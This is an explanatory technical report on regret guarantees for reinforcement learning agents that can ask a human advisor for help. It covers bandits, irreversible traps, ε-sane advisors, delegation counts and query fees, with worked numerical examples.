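# Regret guarantees for learning agents that share control with a human overseer

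## What do regret and shared control mean?

Regret measures how much reward a decision-maker loses, compared with a chosen standard, while it learns what to do. In shared control, a human and a machine divide the decisions in a task, as when a driver uses a driver-assistance system, or a surgeon supervises a surgical robot and takes over when the operation gets difficult. Theorists who study the two together ask how low a learning machine's regret can be if it may leave some decisions to a human, and how often it must do so.

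The machine in these theorems is a reinforcement learning agent, a program that acts in an environment it does not know in advance, usually receives a numerical reward after each action, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The human is called a mentor, teacher, expert or overseer in different papers. This report uses "advisor" for all of them.

### Regret in a bandit

The simplest environment is a bandit, which consists only of a set of actions. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*). A gambler faces a row of machines and must repeatedly choose where to put the next coin.

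A gambler chooses between two machines on each play. Machine A pays a dollar with probability 0.8 and machine B with probability 0.6, but the gambler does not know these odds. Let the horizon, the number of plays that count, be T = 1,000. Someone who knew the odds would play A every time and expect $800. A gambler who flips a coin to choose a machine before each play expects $700, so the coin-flipper's regret is $100. Over 2,000 plays it is $200. This regret is linear in the horizon because the expected loss stays at ten cents per play.

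A more sensible gambler tries each machine 50 times and then stays with the one that paid more. The 50 tries of B cost 50 × $0.20 = $10. B also has roughly a one-in-eighty chance of coming out ahead in the trial, which adds about $2 of expected regret over the remaining 900 plays, for a total of about $12. But if the horizon grows to a million plays and the trial stays at 50 plays each, that one-in-eighty chance of being stuck with B costs about $2,500 on average. Regret still grows linearly with the horizon, though with a smaller slope.

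Lengthening the trial as the horizon T grows fixes this. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) shows that with a well-chosen trial length, the regret of this "explore-first" method grows no faster than T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. A horizon 1,000 times longer then brings only about 100 times the regret, so the average loss per play falls to about a tenth. Regret that grows more slowly than the horizon is called sublinear, and showing that regret is sublinear is the usual way to express mathematically that an agent learns its environment.

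These sums compare the gambler with the machine that is best on average. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this pseudo-regret and distinguish it from a stricter measure, which uses the machine that paid best in the actual run. Most regret bounds for shared control concern pseudo-regret.

Some theorems aim for more than sublinear regret. The table gives one example of each rate of growth.

| Horizon T | Linear regret, 0.1 × T | Sublinear regret, √T | Subconstant regret, 1/√T |
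|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains that subconstant regret means the total loss is smaller for longer planned horizons. The running total still cannot shrink during a run. An agent set to run for a million steps uses more cautious settings from its first step than an agent set to run for a hundred.

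The guarantee needs to be this strong because the "loss" may be a probability of disaster, and a long run is safe only if the total risk goes to zero. Suppose an agent runs a risk of 1/√T at each of T steps. Its average risk goes to zero as T grows, so it does well by the ordinary standard. But at T = 10,000 it has a 1% chance of disaster on each of 10,000 steps, which makes disaster almost certain.

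### States, horizons and discounting

In most tasks an action also changes the situation the agent faces next. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. Each action yields a reward and moves the world to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, given the current state and perhaps the history. A bandit is an MDP with a single state.

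When there are several states, a poor action can reduce later rewards as well as the current one, because it may leave the agent in a worse state. It may even lead to a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover the loss. Whether regret counts these later losses depends on how it is defined. Plaut and colleagues run the agent and the benchmark separately from the same starting state and subtract one total reward from the other, so each total includes the later effects of its own run's actions. *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2020) instead compares the learner at each step with the best that anyone could do from the state the learner has reached. Under this definition, a learner that has driven into a ditch is compared with the best possible driver in the same ditch, so it can have low regret from then on. Two theorems with bounds of the same size may therefore offer very different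 protection.

There are also two ways to specify how far ahead the agent should look: a fixed horizon of T steps, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With a discount factor, a reward n steps in the future counts γ^n times as much as a reward now. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which serves as an effective horizon. In *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026), for example, a daily discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to 100 trading days, and a weekly factor of 0.95 to 20 weeks.

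Under discounting, authors report regret on two scales. Cumulative regret is the discounted sum of the losses, which can be as large as 1/(1−γ) if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Normalised regret is this sum multiplied by (1−γ), so it lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as an average loss per step. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives one bound in both forms. Cumulative regret is at most of order (1−γ)^(−3/4), so normalised regret is at most of order (1−γ)^(1/4).

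In terms of the effective horizon H = 1/(1−γ), the cumulative regret bound is H^(3/4) and the normalised bound is H^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, γ = 0.9999 gives H = 10,000, a cumulative bound of 1,000 and a normalised bound of 0.1. At H = 100 million, the bounds are 1 million and 0.01. This is ordinary sublinear regret, since the total keeps growing but more slowly than the horizon. It is easy to mistake for subconstant regret because the normalised figure goes to zero.

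### Regret against whom?

Regret is always measured against a benchmark policy. Kosoy uses the optimal policy, which collects the most expected reward in the environment. Plaut and colleagues use the advisor's own policy, which may be worse than optimal.

In the slot machine example, regret against an advisor can differ greatly from regret against the optimal policy. Suppose an advisor plays machine A 70% of the time and machine B 30% of the time, for an expected 74 cents a play. An agent that leaves every play to this advisor has zero regret against the advisor over any horizon. Against the optimal policy, it loses six cents a play, so its regret grows linearly, reaching $60 after 1,000 plays and $60,000 after a million. The explore-first gambler has $12 of regret against the optimal policy over 1,000 plays. It earns $788 to the advisor's $740, so its regret against the advisor is minus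 $48.

If the advisor is optimal, the two benchmarks are the same. Otherwise, a guarantee against the advisor's policy ensures only that the agent does about as well as the advisor, so a designer who reads "no regret" in an abstract needs to check which benchmark the term refers to.

### Three ways to share control

Engineers were sharing control between people and machines long before anyone proved regret bounds for it. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a review by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), sorts the schemes for robotic arms and similar devices by how they settle "who controls what and when". They range from passing control between the person and the machine at definite moments to continuously mixing both parties' commands. Work on regret covers both ends of this range, and who decides on a handover matters a good deal.

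In the asking arrangement, the agent decides when to involve the advisor. Kosoy's version adds a "delegate" action to the agent's ordinary ones. When the agent delegates, the advisor picks an ordinary action, which affects the world exactly as if the agent had chosen it, and the agent sees both the action and the resulting state. In the version of Plaut and colleagues, the agent sends a query, and the advisor shows what they would do in the present state. The agent often does the same, but the algorithm also sends some queries only to learn from the answer, and the agent then carries out its own choice. Queries and delegations therefore differ slightly, and a bound on one need not be a bound on the other.

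A rule separate from both the human and the machine can also decide who has control. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) considers a team whose human and machine members each have their own policy. At every step, a switching policy gives control to one member based on the state and who acted last. The total cost depends on what happens in the environment, who is in control, and each change of control, because a handover puts a mental load on the human. The algorithm learns the switching policy, and its regret is measured against the best switching policy for that team. The paper proves that regret grows roughly as √T and tests the method in a simulated driving task with obstacles. If neither the human nor the machine ever takes the best action in some state, switching cannot produce that action, and the resulting shortfall is not counted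 as regret.

Finally, both parties may act on the same step. In robotics this usually means blending their commands. In the common formula, given by Farhadi and colleagues, the final command is (1−α) times the human's command plus α times the machine's, with α between 0 (all human) and 1 (all machine). *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats all-or-nothing switching as a special case in which the weight jumps between 0 and 1.

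The regret theory of simultaneous control looks rather different, since the two actions need not be of the same kind. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human who knows what the task currently requires and an assistant who does not. In each round the human acts, the assistant sees that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The human's action therefore contributes to the task and gives the assistant evidence about what the task requires. For example, a cook who reaches for the flour has started on the dough and has also given the helper a reason to heat the oven.

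The benchmark here is the best fixed pair of policies, one for each party, chosen with hindsight. Regret compares the two parties' reward with only a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what that best pair would earn, to limit computing time. The parties can therefore have zero regret and still earn over a third less than the best pair.

### Why count the queries?

The reward normally does not include the advisor's time. An agent that asked at every step and copied the answer would have zero regret against the advisor, but it would take over none of the work. A regret bound for an agent that can ask for advice therefore also needs a bound on how often it asks.

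Plaut and colleagues require both regret and the number of times the agent asks for help to be sublinear in the horizon. The agent's average performance then approaches the advisor's, and the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero. Kosoy also bounds the number of delegations separately from regret, with a bound that grows as (1−γ)^(−1/4). For an effective horizon of 10,000, ignoring constants, the bounds are ten delegations and a cumulative regret of 1,000.

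Other papers treat the advisor's time differently. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner has a fixed budget of queries and must decide when to use them. Vandenhof (2020), in *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, imposes a fixed penalty per query, so that asking and acting are measured on a single scale. Plaut and colleagues considered merging their two objectives in this way, but saw no clear way to choose the relative weight. Bounding regret and queries separately avoids that choice, because if both are sublinear, then regret plus any fixed penalty per query is sublinear too.

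The asking protocol is older than all of these results and goes back to Clouse's 1996 dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. Clouse published a technical report with the same title in 1997. Clouse called the method "ask for help" and tried two rules for when to ask. One spread the requests evenly over the learning process. The other had the learner ask when its estimates of the long-run value of the available actions were all close together, which Clouse took as a sign that it was unsure what to do.

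Under the second rule, the learner asks when its estimates of the actions' values are nearly equal. If those estimates are right, a mistake there would matter little. In a maze, where one wrong step is easy to undo, the values are close almost everywhere, so the rule is a poor guide to when to ask.

Vandenhof kept Clouse's name for the protocol and used a maze and the Atari game Freeway to test a learner that weighs the burden of a query against its likely benefit. Kosoy renamed the setting "delegative reinforcement learning". Clouse's learner could ask for help to learn faster, whereas Kosoy's agent delegates when it cannot yet rule out that its intended action would do permanent damage. Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for an agent that relies on human help in this way.

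## Why can an agent not learn safely by itself when some mistakes are permanent?

The gambler in the slot machine example finds the better machine by playing both, and each play of the worse one costs 20 cents. Plaut and colleagues point out that most learning algorithms with regret guarantees similarly learn by essentially trying every possible behaviour. This works when every mistake does little harm, but it fails when one of the behaviours does permanent damage. A very small example shows that no cleverer algorithm can avoid this problem.

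### Two environments that look the same

Kosoy describes an environment with two states and two actions, a and b. As long as the agent takes action a, it stays in the first state and receives a reward of 1 per step. If it ever takes action b, it moves to the second state, a trap where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment is identical except that the actions are swapped, so b earns the reward and a leads to the trap. The agent does not know which environment it is in.

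The proof depends only on the agent's first action. Before acting, the agent has seen nothing that differs between the environments, so it takes action a with the same probability p in both. In the first environment, action b leads to the trap, so with probability 1−p the agent loses the whole T that the optimal policy would have earned, and its expected regret is at least (1−p)T. In the second environment, action a leads to the trap, so its expected regret is at least pT. These two bounds add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more.

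An agent that flips a coin has a regret of at least T/2 in both environments. An agent that always starts with a has no regret in the first and a regret of T in the second. Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two, regardless of its memory or computing power, because the argument does not depend on how the agent determines p. The agent knows which environment it is in after one step, but by then it may be in the trap.

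With a good guess about the environment, an agent's average loss is proportional to the chance that the guess is wrong. If action a is safe in 99 cases out of 100, an agent that starts with a loses T/100 on average, which still grows linearly with T.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) call the same problem "Heaven or Hell" in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, an earlier version of the paper by Plaut and colleagues. One action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. If the agent avoids an untried action, it may miss Heaven, but if it tries the action, it may end up in Hell.

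An advisor who knows the safe action solves the problem by taking it once, since the agent can watch and repeat it. Theorists who don't assume an advisor have to assume something else, and most assume that no mistake is permanent.

### What the usual assumptions give up

In episodic learning, the agent returns to its starting state after a fixed number of steps. If an episode of Kosoy's example lasts 100 steps, a wrong first action adds 100 to the agent's regret. The agent has then learned which action is safe and makes no further mistakes, so its total regret is at most 100 however many episodes follow.

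But somebody has to carry out the reset. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach and can make no more progress until an outside party, such as a human supervisor, puts the object back. Such a reset is also a form of human help, given after the mistake instead of before it. No reset can undo some kinds of damage, such as a surgical robot killing the patient. Kosoy accepts repeated fatal mistakes where the agent can train in a reliable simulator, but not where the simulator misses important intricacies of the physical world, as it might for a spacecraft or a rescue.

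Many regret bounds assume a communicating MDP, in which some policy leads from any state to any other. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) explains that under this assumption it is always possible to recover from taking a wrong action once. What matters is then how long recovery takes. The usual measure is the diameter D, which is the largest expected number of steps from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states.

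The regret bound then depends on the diameter D. For an MDP with S states and A actions, the UCRL2 algorithm (Jaksch et al., 2010) has regret of order DS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) lowers the bound to √(DΓSAT) for a variant of UCRL2, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action.

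The guarantee weakens gradually as mistakes become harder to undo. Suppose Kosoy's trap has an exit that opens with probability 1/D on each step. The agent then needs D steps on average to get out, so the diameter is D. With two states, two actions and Γ = 2, the improved bound is √(8DT), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, the bound for D = 100 is about 28,000, or less than 3% of the reward at stake. For D = 1,000,000, where escape takes about as long as the whole run, the bound is about 2.8 million, which is more than the agent could possibly lose and therefore useless. If the trap has no exit, the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

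Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric also relaxed the assumption with an algorithm, TUCRL, which they describe as efficient in any finite MDP without prior knowledge. Their algorithm is meant for models that include states that are transient or that no policy can reach. For example, in the mountain car task, a standard test in which a car has to get up a hill, some combinations of speed and position are physically impossible. A trap that the agent can enter with one wrong action and never leave is a different problem, so their result does not contradict Kosoy's argument.

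**Regret relative to past errors.** It is also possible to keep the trap and judge the agent only from the state it has reached, like the driver in the ditch. Write s_t for the agent's state at step t, a_t for its action and π for the advisor's policy. Regret is then the expected value of

Σ r(s_t, π(s_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t),

where both sums run over the agent's own states.

Suppose the agent is in Kosoy's first environment and takes action b on the first of 1,000 steps, while the advisor would always take action a.

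| Step | Agent's reward | Advisor's reward in the agent's state | Advisor's reward on a separate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 to 1,000, in total | 0 | 0 | 998 |
| All steps | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |

The agent's regret is 1 by the relative measure and would still be 1 after a million steps, so it counts as a success by that measure even though it has lost everything it could have earned. Measured against the advisor's separate run, its regret is 1,000.

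Some authors use the advisor's long-term value from the agent's state instead of the immediate reward. Plaut and colleagues note that this makes no difference here, because the value is scaled to be at most 1, so the error still adds at most 1 to the total. Some episodic results rely on the same measure without any reset. Kosoy describes them as comparing the agent in each episode with an optimal policy that takes over where the agent's earlier episodes ended, so if the agent has already fallen into a trap, the optimal policy starts in that trap too. Kosoy adds that algorithms with sublinear regret in this sense, over sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they have a phase of random exploration.

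A smaller body of work assumes that some mistakes are permanent and gives the agent enough knowledge in advance to avoid them. It mostly uses constrained MDPs, in which the agent must satisfy a safety constraint as well as collect reward. If the agent knows the exact constraint, it knows which actions are catastrophic and can avoid them. But the designer then has to specify every catastrophic action before the agent starts, which is seldom possible in practice.

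Knowing one safe policy is a weaker requirement, but it is not enough. Plaut and colleagues show this with a variant of Heaven or Hell, which they suggest calling "Heaven or Hell or Purgatory". It adds a third action that keeps the agent where it is and gives a reward of 0. This action is always safe, but the agent learns nothing about the other two by taking it. An agent that waits for k steps and then guesses loses k from waiting and, on average over the two possible arrangements, half of the remaining T−k. Waiting therefore increases the average regret, and an agent that waits forever loses T.

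The papers that do get results from a known safe policy add further assumptions, typically that the harm from any one step is bounded and that the safe policy stays strictly below the constraint's limit. Suppose the constraint allows an expected harm of 0.10 per step, the safe policy causes 0.04, and no action causes more than 1. The agent can then try an unknown action on about one step in 16 and still keep to the limit. This is a reasonable way to manage wear on a machine, but it does not help when the harm is the loss of the machine and the limit is zero.

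### Trying a policy out before using it

Outside help can take forms other than advice. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same impossibility. It studies multi-chain MDPs, which can contain two or more groups of states that the agent cannot leave once it is inside. The learner may request a roll-out, in which it specifies a policy and receives a record of what happens when that policy runs from the current state. In Kosoy's example, one roll-out of action a would let the agent tell the two environments apart before it took any action itself.

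An advisor has to know what to do, whereas a helper who supplies roll-outs needs only a way to find out what a policy would lead to without suffering the consequences. In a real operating theatre, though, a competent surgeon to give advice may be easier to find than a safe way to test a policy.

The algorithm requests roll-outs only when it needs them. Maillard and colleagues prove that, in a large class of multi-chain MDPs, what they call its active regret grows as √T, while the number of roll-out transitions grows only as log T. It also did better in illustrative grid worlds than UCRL and R-Max, two standard algorithms that explore without help.

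The √T bound of Maillard and colleagues hides a dependence on the environment. According to Plaut and colleagues, the bound contains a parameter γ* (unrelated to the discount factor γ) that roughly measures how much damage an action can do. In one fixed environment γ* is a constant, so the regret is sublinear in T. Plaut and colleagues want a single bound that covers all environments at each horizon T. For any T, there are environments in which one action causes a loss of about T, so by that standard the bound is linear in the worst case. It may still be enough for a designer who can limit the damage from any one action.

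### Doing nothing instead of asking

An advisor may be unavailable, or too expensive to provide for every deployed system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies what an agent can achieve without an advisor if it can always decline to act. In each round the agent sees an input x, a list of n numbers describing the situation, and either abstains or commits. If it abstains, it receives 0. If it commits, it carries out a policy it already has, for a reward that is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. Regret compares each choice with the better option for that input. When the agent abstains, it does not learn what reward it would have received by committing.

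For some inputs, this is the same problem as Purgatory. Liaw and Plaut place every input at distance T from the origin, which represents fully familiar situations, and consider two reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart until it commits. Under one, committing always gives a reward of 1, so an agent that never commits misses out on a total of T. Under the other, a single commitment gives a reward of 1−LT, where L is a constant, and so loses about as much reward as the entire run can provide. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this case, so having a safe action is not enough by itself.

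Two assumptions let the agent make small mistakes near the origin and learn from them. The first is that the reward for committing is above 0 at the origin, so the policy is known to work in familiar situations. The second is that this reward is L-Lipschitz, which means that moving the input by a distance d changes the reward by at most L × d. Together, they ensure that the reward for committing at distance d from the origin is never less than −Ld. In Kosoy's example, the agent cannot learn this way because it cannot recover from its first mistake.

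The algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and abstains on any input outside it. For a million rounds the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 one bad commitment loses about 14 at most. Inside the ball, the algorithm divides the space into small cubes and tracks the average reward it has received in each. It commits in a cube until even a generous estimate of the reward there, with allowances for noise and for variation within the cube, is negative. After that, it always abstains in that cube.

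This order of precautions matters because an ordinary bandit algorithm begins by trying every action at least once, and a single try can make expected regret infinite. Liaw and Plaut prove that if the inputs have an infinite average distance from the origin, this happens for some reward function when the agent commits in the first round regardless of the input.

The regret bound assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Committing inside the ball adds regret of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1), and abstaining outside it adds at most T times the probability that an input falls there. That probability goes to zero as the ball grows, so the total regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution.

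The guarantee is sublinear, but it can take many rounds to become useful. With a single input number, the first term is T^(2/3) × (ln T)², which is about 1.9 million at a million rounds, ignoring constants. An agent that always abstained would lose at most 1 million. At a billion rounds, the term is about 430 million, which is below the 1 billion that such an agent could lose. With ten input numbers, the exponent rises to 11/12. The second term can also be large if unfamiliar inputs are common. For example, if the chance of an input beyond distance r falls only as 1/r, the agent still abstains in about 7% of a million rounds.

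An advisor gives an agent a safe move when it is unsure and shows it what to do in unfamiliar situations. Liaw and Plaut's agent replaces the safe move with abstaining. In place of the advisor's guidance, it starts from what it already knows near the origin and works outwards, giving up any reward it might have earned further away. This approach works only where doing nothing is harmless, so it suits a program that may decline to answer a question but hardly a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

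The model also has no inescapable trap states, because the inputs keep arriving as before whatever the agent has done. A loss of T in one round ruins a run of T rounds, but Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the agent can make up for any given loss over a long enough horizon. They leave inescapable trap states to future work.

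## Why can an agent that always defers fail to achieve sublinear regret?

An agent can stay out of traps by deferring every decision to an advisor that never enters one. But an advisor that avoids all permanent damage can still make small mistakes forever, and an agent that always defers makes them too. Kosoy's condition on the advisor allows such mistakes.

### What makes an advisor ε-sane?

The condition rests on two quantities. V(s) is the most discounted reward that any policy can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the most that it can expect if it takes action a first. Kosoy normalises both, as with regret, and uses them to pick out two kinds of action in each state:

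- A safe action has the highest Q(s, a) in the limit as γ approaches 1. A delay of any fixed length costs nothing in this limit, so an action is unsafe only if it reduces what the agent can earn in the long run.
- A long-run optimal action has the highest Q(s, a) for every γ close enough to 1. Here delays do count. The usual technical name is "Blackwell optimal".

An advisor is ε-sane, for a number ε between 0 and 1, if in every state they take only safe actions and take some long-run optimal action with probability above ε.

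Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels from the shelves to the loading bay. A short corridor takes 10 steps, a long one takes 40, and a staircase destroys the robot. The long corridor is safe because one 30-step detour doesn't change the average over an endless run. Only the short corridor is long-run optimal, however. A slow advisor who picks the short corridor on 5% of trips and the long one on 95% is ε-sane for every ε below 0.05. A careless advisor who picks the short corridor on 99.9% of trips and the staircase on 0.1% is not ε-sane for any ε. Over 10,000 trips, the slow advisor wastes about 285,000 steps, and the careless one almost certainly destroys the robot.

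The definition of Q(s, a) assumes optimal behaviour after action a. The long corridor therefore counts as safe because taking it once reduces the return only slightly, but the definition doesn't limit how often the advisor takes it.

### An advisor who chooses at random

In a bandit, every action is safe. Taking an action whose reward is 0.5 below the best one loses 0.5 once, and the agent can take the best action from the next step on. On the normalised scale the loss is 0.5 × (1−γ), which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Kosoy points out that even an advisor who picks actions at random is therefore ε-sane in a bandit, as long as ε is below 1 divided by the number of actions. An agent that always delegates to this advisor keeps acting at random, so its normalised regret does not go to zero unless all the actions have the same reward.

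If one of ten actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give 0, an advisor who picks uniformly at random averages 0.1 per step, while someone who knew the best action would get 1. If an agent always defers to this advisor, its expected regret grows linearly at 0.9 per step, reaching 9,000 after 10,000 steps and 900,000 after a million. With discounting, its normalised regret is 0.9 for every discount factor γ.

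An agent can do far better with the same advisor. If it knows that no action gives a reward above 1, it can delegate until it sees a reward of 1 and then repeat that action itself. This takes ten delegations on average, nine of which give no reward, so its expected regret is 9 regardless of how long it runs. An agent that always defers sees the same evidence just as early but keeps delegating instead of using it.

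With noisy rewards, one payment no longer settles the matter, but an agent can still learn cheaply without any advisor. A standard bandit algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) takes the average reward that each action has paid so far and adds a bonus, which shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. It then plays the action with the highest total. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, prove that its expected regret over T steps is at most

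10 × log(T²/δ) × Σ 1/Δ(a),

where Δ(a) is how much less action a pays on average than the best action, the sum runs over all the worse actions, and δ is a small number that the designer chooses. The bound holds for noise with a standard deviation of 1.

In the ten-action example, each of the nine worse actions has Δ(a) = 1. With δ = 0.01, the UCB bound is about 2,100 over 10,000 steps and 2,900 over a million. Making the horizon 100 times longer therefore adds about 800 to the UCB bound, but it multiplies the loss from always deferring by 100. Chen and colleagues can guarantee regret of order √(AT) for A actions, up to logarithmic factors, even without knowing the gaps.

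Few human advisors are as bad as a random one. Suppose instead that the advisor takes the rewarded action 99% of the time. Always deferring then gives a regret of 100 over 10,000 steps, far below the theorem's bound of 2,100 for UCB. UCB's bound becomes lower than the regret from always deferring only after about 270,000 steps. Always deferring may therefore be sensible for a short task with a good advisor, even though its regret is linear.

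### How low regret limits delegation

Chen and colleagues write the regret in a bandit as a sum over actions, in which each action contributes Δ(a) times the number of times the agent plays it. The same bookkeeping works for delegation. If the advisor picks action a with probability υ(a), independently on each step, their average shortfall is

Δ = Σ υ(a) Δ(a).

Each delegation adds Δ to the expected regret. A step on which the agent acts for itself adds zero or more, because no action pays more than the best one. So if D is the number of delegations,

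expected regret ≥ Δ × E[D].

If the advisor has a fixed shortfall above zero, regret can be sublinear only if the expected number of delegations is sublinear. In the ten-action example, an agent that must keep its expected regret to 90 can delegate at most 100 times on average, however well it plays the rest of the time. An agent that delegates on a small fixed share of the steps still has linear regret. If it delegates on 1% of steps and otherwise plays perfectly, it loses 90 over 10,000 steps and 9,000 over a million.

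The inequality holds in only one direction, because an agent that always plays one of the nine worthless actions never delegates but still loses 1 on every step.

The result also depends on the shortfall staying fixed. An advisor who is still learning the task might have a shortfall of 1/√t at step t. Always deferring to this advisor gives a total regret of about 2√T, which is sublinear and comes to about 200 over 10,000 steps.

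With discounting, a delegation at step n adds γ^n × Δ to the cumulative regret, so very late delegations add almost nothing. But during the first H steps, where H is the effective horizon, γ^n stays above roughly 1/e, or 37%, so the expected number of delegations in that period is at most about 2.7 times the cumulative regret, divided by Δ.

So Kosoy's regret bound alone only weakly limits delegation. At an effective horizon of 10,000, it would allow about 3,000 delegations to the random advisor, whereas the separate bound on delegations is about ten.

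### Why the inequality changes when there are states

In an MDP, an action also affects later rewards, so the shortfall has to include them. Kosoy proves that normalised regret is the expected value of

Σ γ^n × (V(s_n) − Q(s_n, a_n)),

where s_n and a_n are the state and the action at step n. As in a bandit, no term is below zero. The difference is that the advisor's shortfall now depends on the state, and it may be zero in some states and large in others.

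Suppose a ship alternates between harbour and sea at each step, regardless of the actions taken. In each place, one of ten actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The advisor is a harbour pilot who always takes the right action in harbour but guesses at random at sea, so the advisor's average shortfall is 0.45 per step. An agent that already knows the right action at sea can act for itself there and delegate in harbour. Over 10,000 steps, it delegates 5,000 times. With the average shortfall used as Δ, the bandit inequality would imply a regret of at least 2,250, but this agent's regret is zero.

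If the advisor falls short of optimal by at least some fixed amount in every state of a certain group, the agent can achieve sublinear regret only if the number of times it delegates in those states is also sublinear. It may keep delegating in other states forever.

Leaving every step to the pilot would incur a loss of 0.45 per step. In the driving simulation of *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020), the human alone and the machine alone also each have linear regret.

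The shortfall is also harder to measure in an MDP, since the reward on the current step can be misleading. An advisor who stops to recharge the warehouse robot earns no reward on that step but may be acting optimally. Choosing the long corridor may not reduce the reward on the first step, even though it adds 30 steps to the robot's trip. The agent therefore needs V and Q to calculate the shortfall, but it does not know them while it is still learning.

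### Measuring against the advisor instead

All of these losses are relative to the optimal policy, so they disappear if the advisor is optimal or if, as in the slot machine example, the advisor's own policy is the benchmark. In either case, an agent that always defers fails only by making too many queries.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) build this into their model by treating asking for help as an action with the same payoff as the advisor's action.

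Zero regret against a poor advisor may be worth very little. In this model, the payoff on each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and regret is the advisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all steps minus the agent's chance. The careless advisor in the warehouse has about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000 trips without using the staircase, so even an agent that took the staircase on its first trip would have a regret of only about 0.005%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes applications should have an advisor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such advisor exists.

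In a bandit, an agent that defers on all steps but one can lose at most 1 relative to the advisor, but in an MDP that one step can trap the agent in a bad state for the rest of the run. Plaut and colleagues split regret into an action-based part, which is the regret relative to past errors described earlier, and a state-based part, which measures the loss from reaching worse states than the advisor would have. If an agent defers after falling into a trap, the action-based part stops growing but the state-based part does not.

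### Charging for each query

Charging a fee for advice makes excessive asking add to the agent's regret. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies a bandit in which the agent sees the reward of its action only if it pays a fixed cost c, and the regret includes c for every reward it chooses to see. If advice carries a fee of c in the same way, an agent that always defers has regret (Δ + c)T against the optimal policy and cT against the advisor.

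The table applies a fee of 0.01 to the ten-action example with the random advisor, over 10,000 steps.

| Expected result | Agent that always defers | Agent that delegates until it sees a payment of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegations | 10,000 | 10 |
| Regret against the best action | 9,000 | 9 |
| Regret against the advisor | 0 | −8,991 |
| Regret against the advisor, plus fees | 100 | −8,990.9 |

Over a million steps, the agent that always defers would incur 10,000 in fees. A lower fee reduces the slope, but the loss is linear for any fixed fee above zero. With no fee, the number of queries does not affect the total. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) also uses a fee of c per observation, so its total observation cost is zero if c is zero.

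In an MDP, regret against the optimal policy is never negative, so with a fee of c per delegation, regret plus fees is at least c times the expected number of delegations. The agent that leaves the harbour to the pilot has no regret, but at 0.01 per delegation it pays 50 over 10,000 steps and 5,000 over a million. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the ship is supposed to manage without a pilot eventually. It isn't a defect for the number of delegations to grow linearly if a pilot will always be available and is worth the fee.

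### Copying the advisor

An agent could also save the advisor's time by learning to copy them, as in imitation learning, where a program learns from a record of an expert's behaviour. The agent's regret against the optimal policy is then the advisor's regret plus whatever the agent loses relative to the advisor. Better imitation can reduce that loss to zero, but the advisor's regret remains, and in a bandit it is Δ × T.

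Guarantees for imitation usually cover only the loss from copying the expert imperfectly. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), for example, the learner sees no rewards, and its regret is measured against the expert's policy. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the quality of the demonstrations as a "ceiling" on performance, so even a perfect imitator can end up with a suboptimal policy.

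A more sophisticated learner cannot always do better from the same record. Suppose there are ten versions of the ten-action bandit, each with a different rewarded action. The random advisor behaves the same way in all of them, so a record of its choices doesn't reveal which version the learner is in. Under any policy the learner adopts, the probabilities of the ten actions add up to 1, so its chance of playing the rewarded action averages 0.1 across the versions. Its loss therefore averages 0.9 per step, the same as the advisor's, and is at least 0.9 per step in at least one version.

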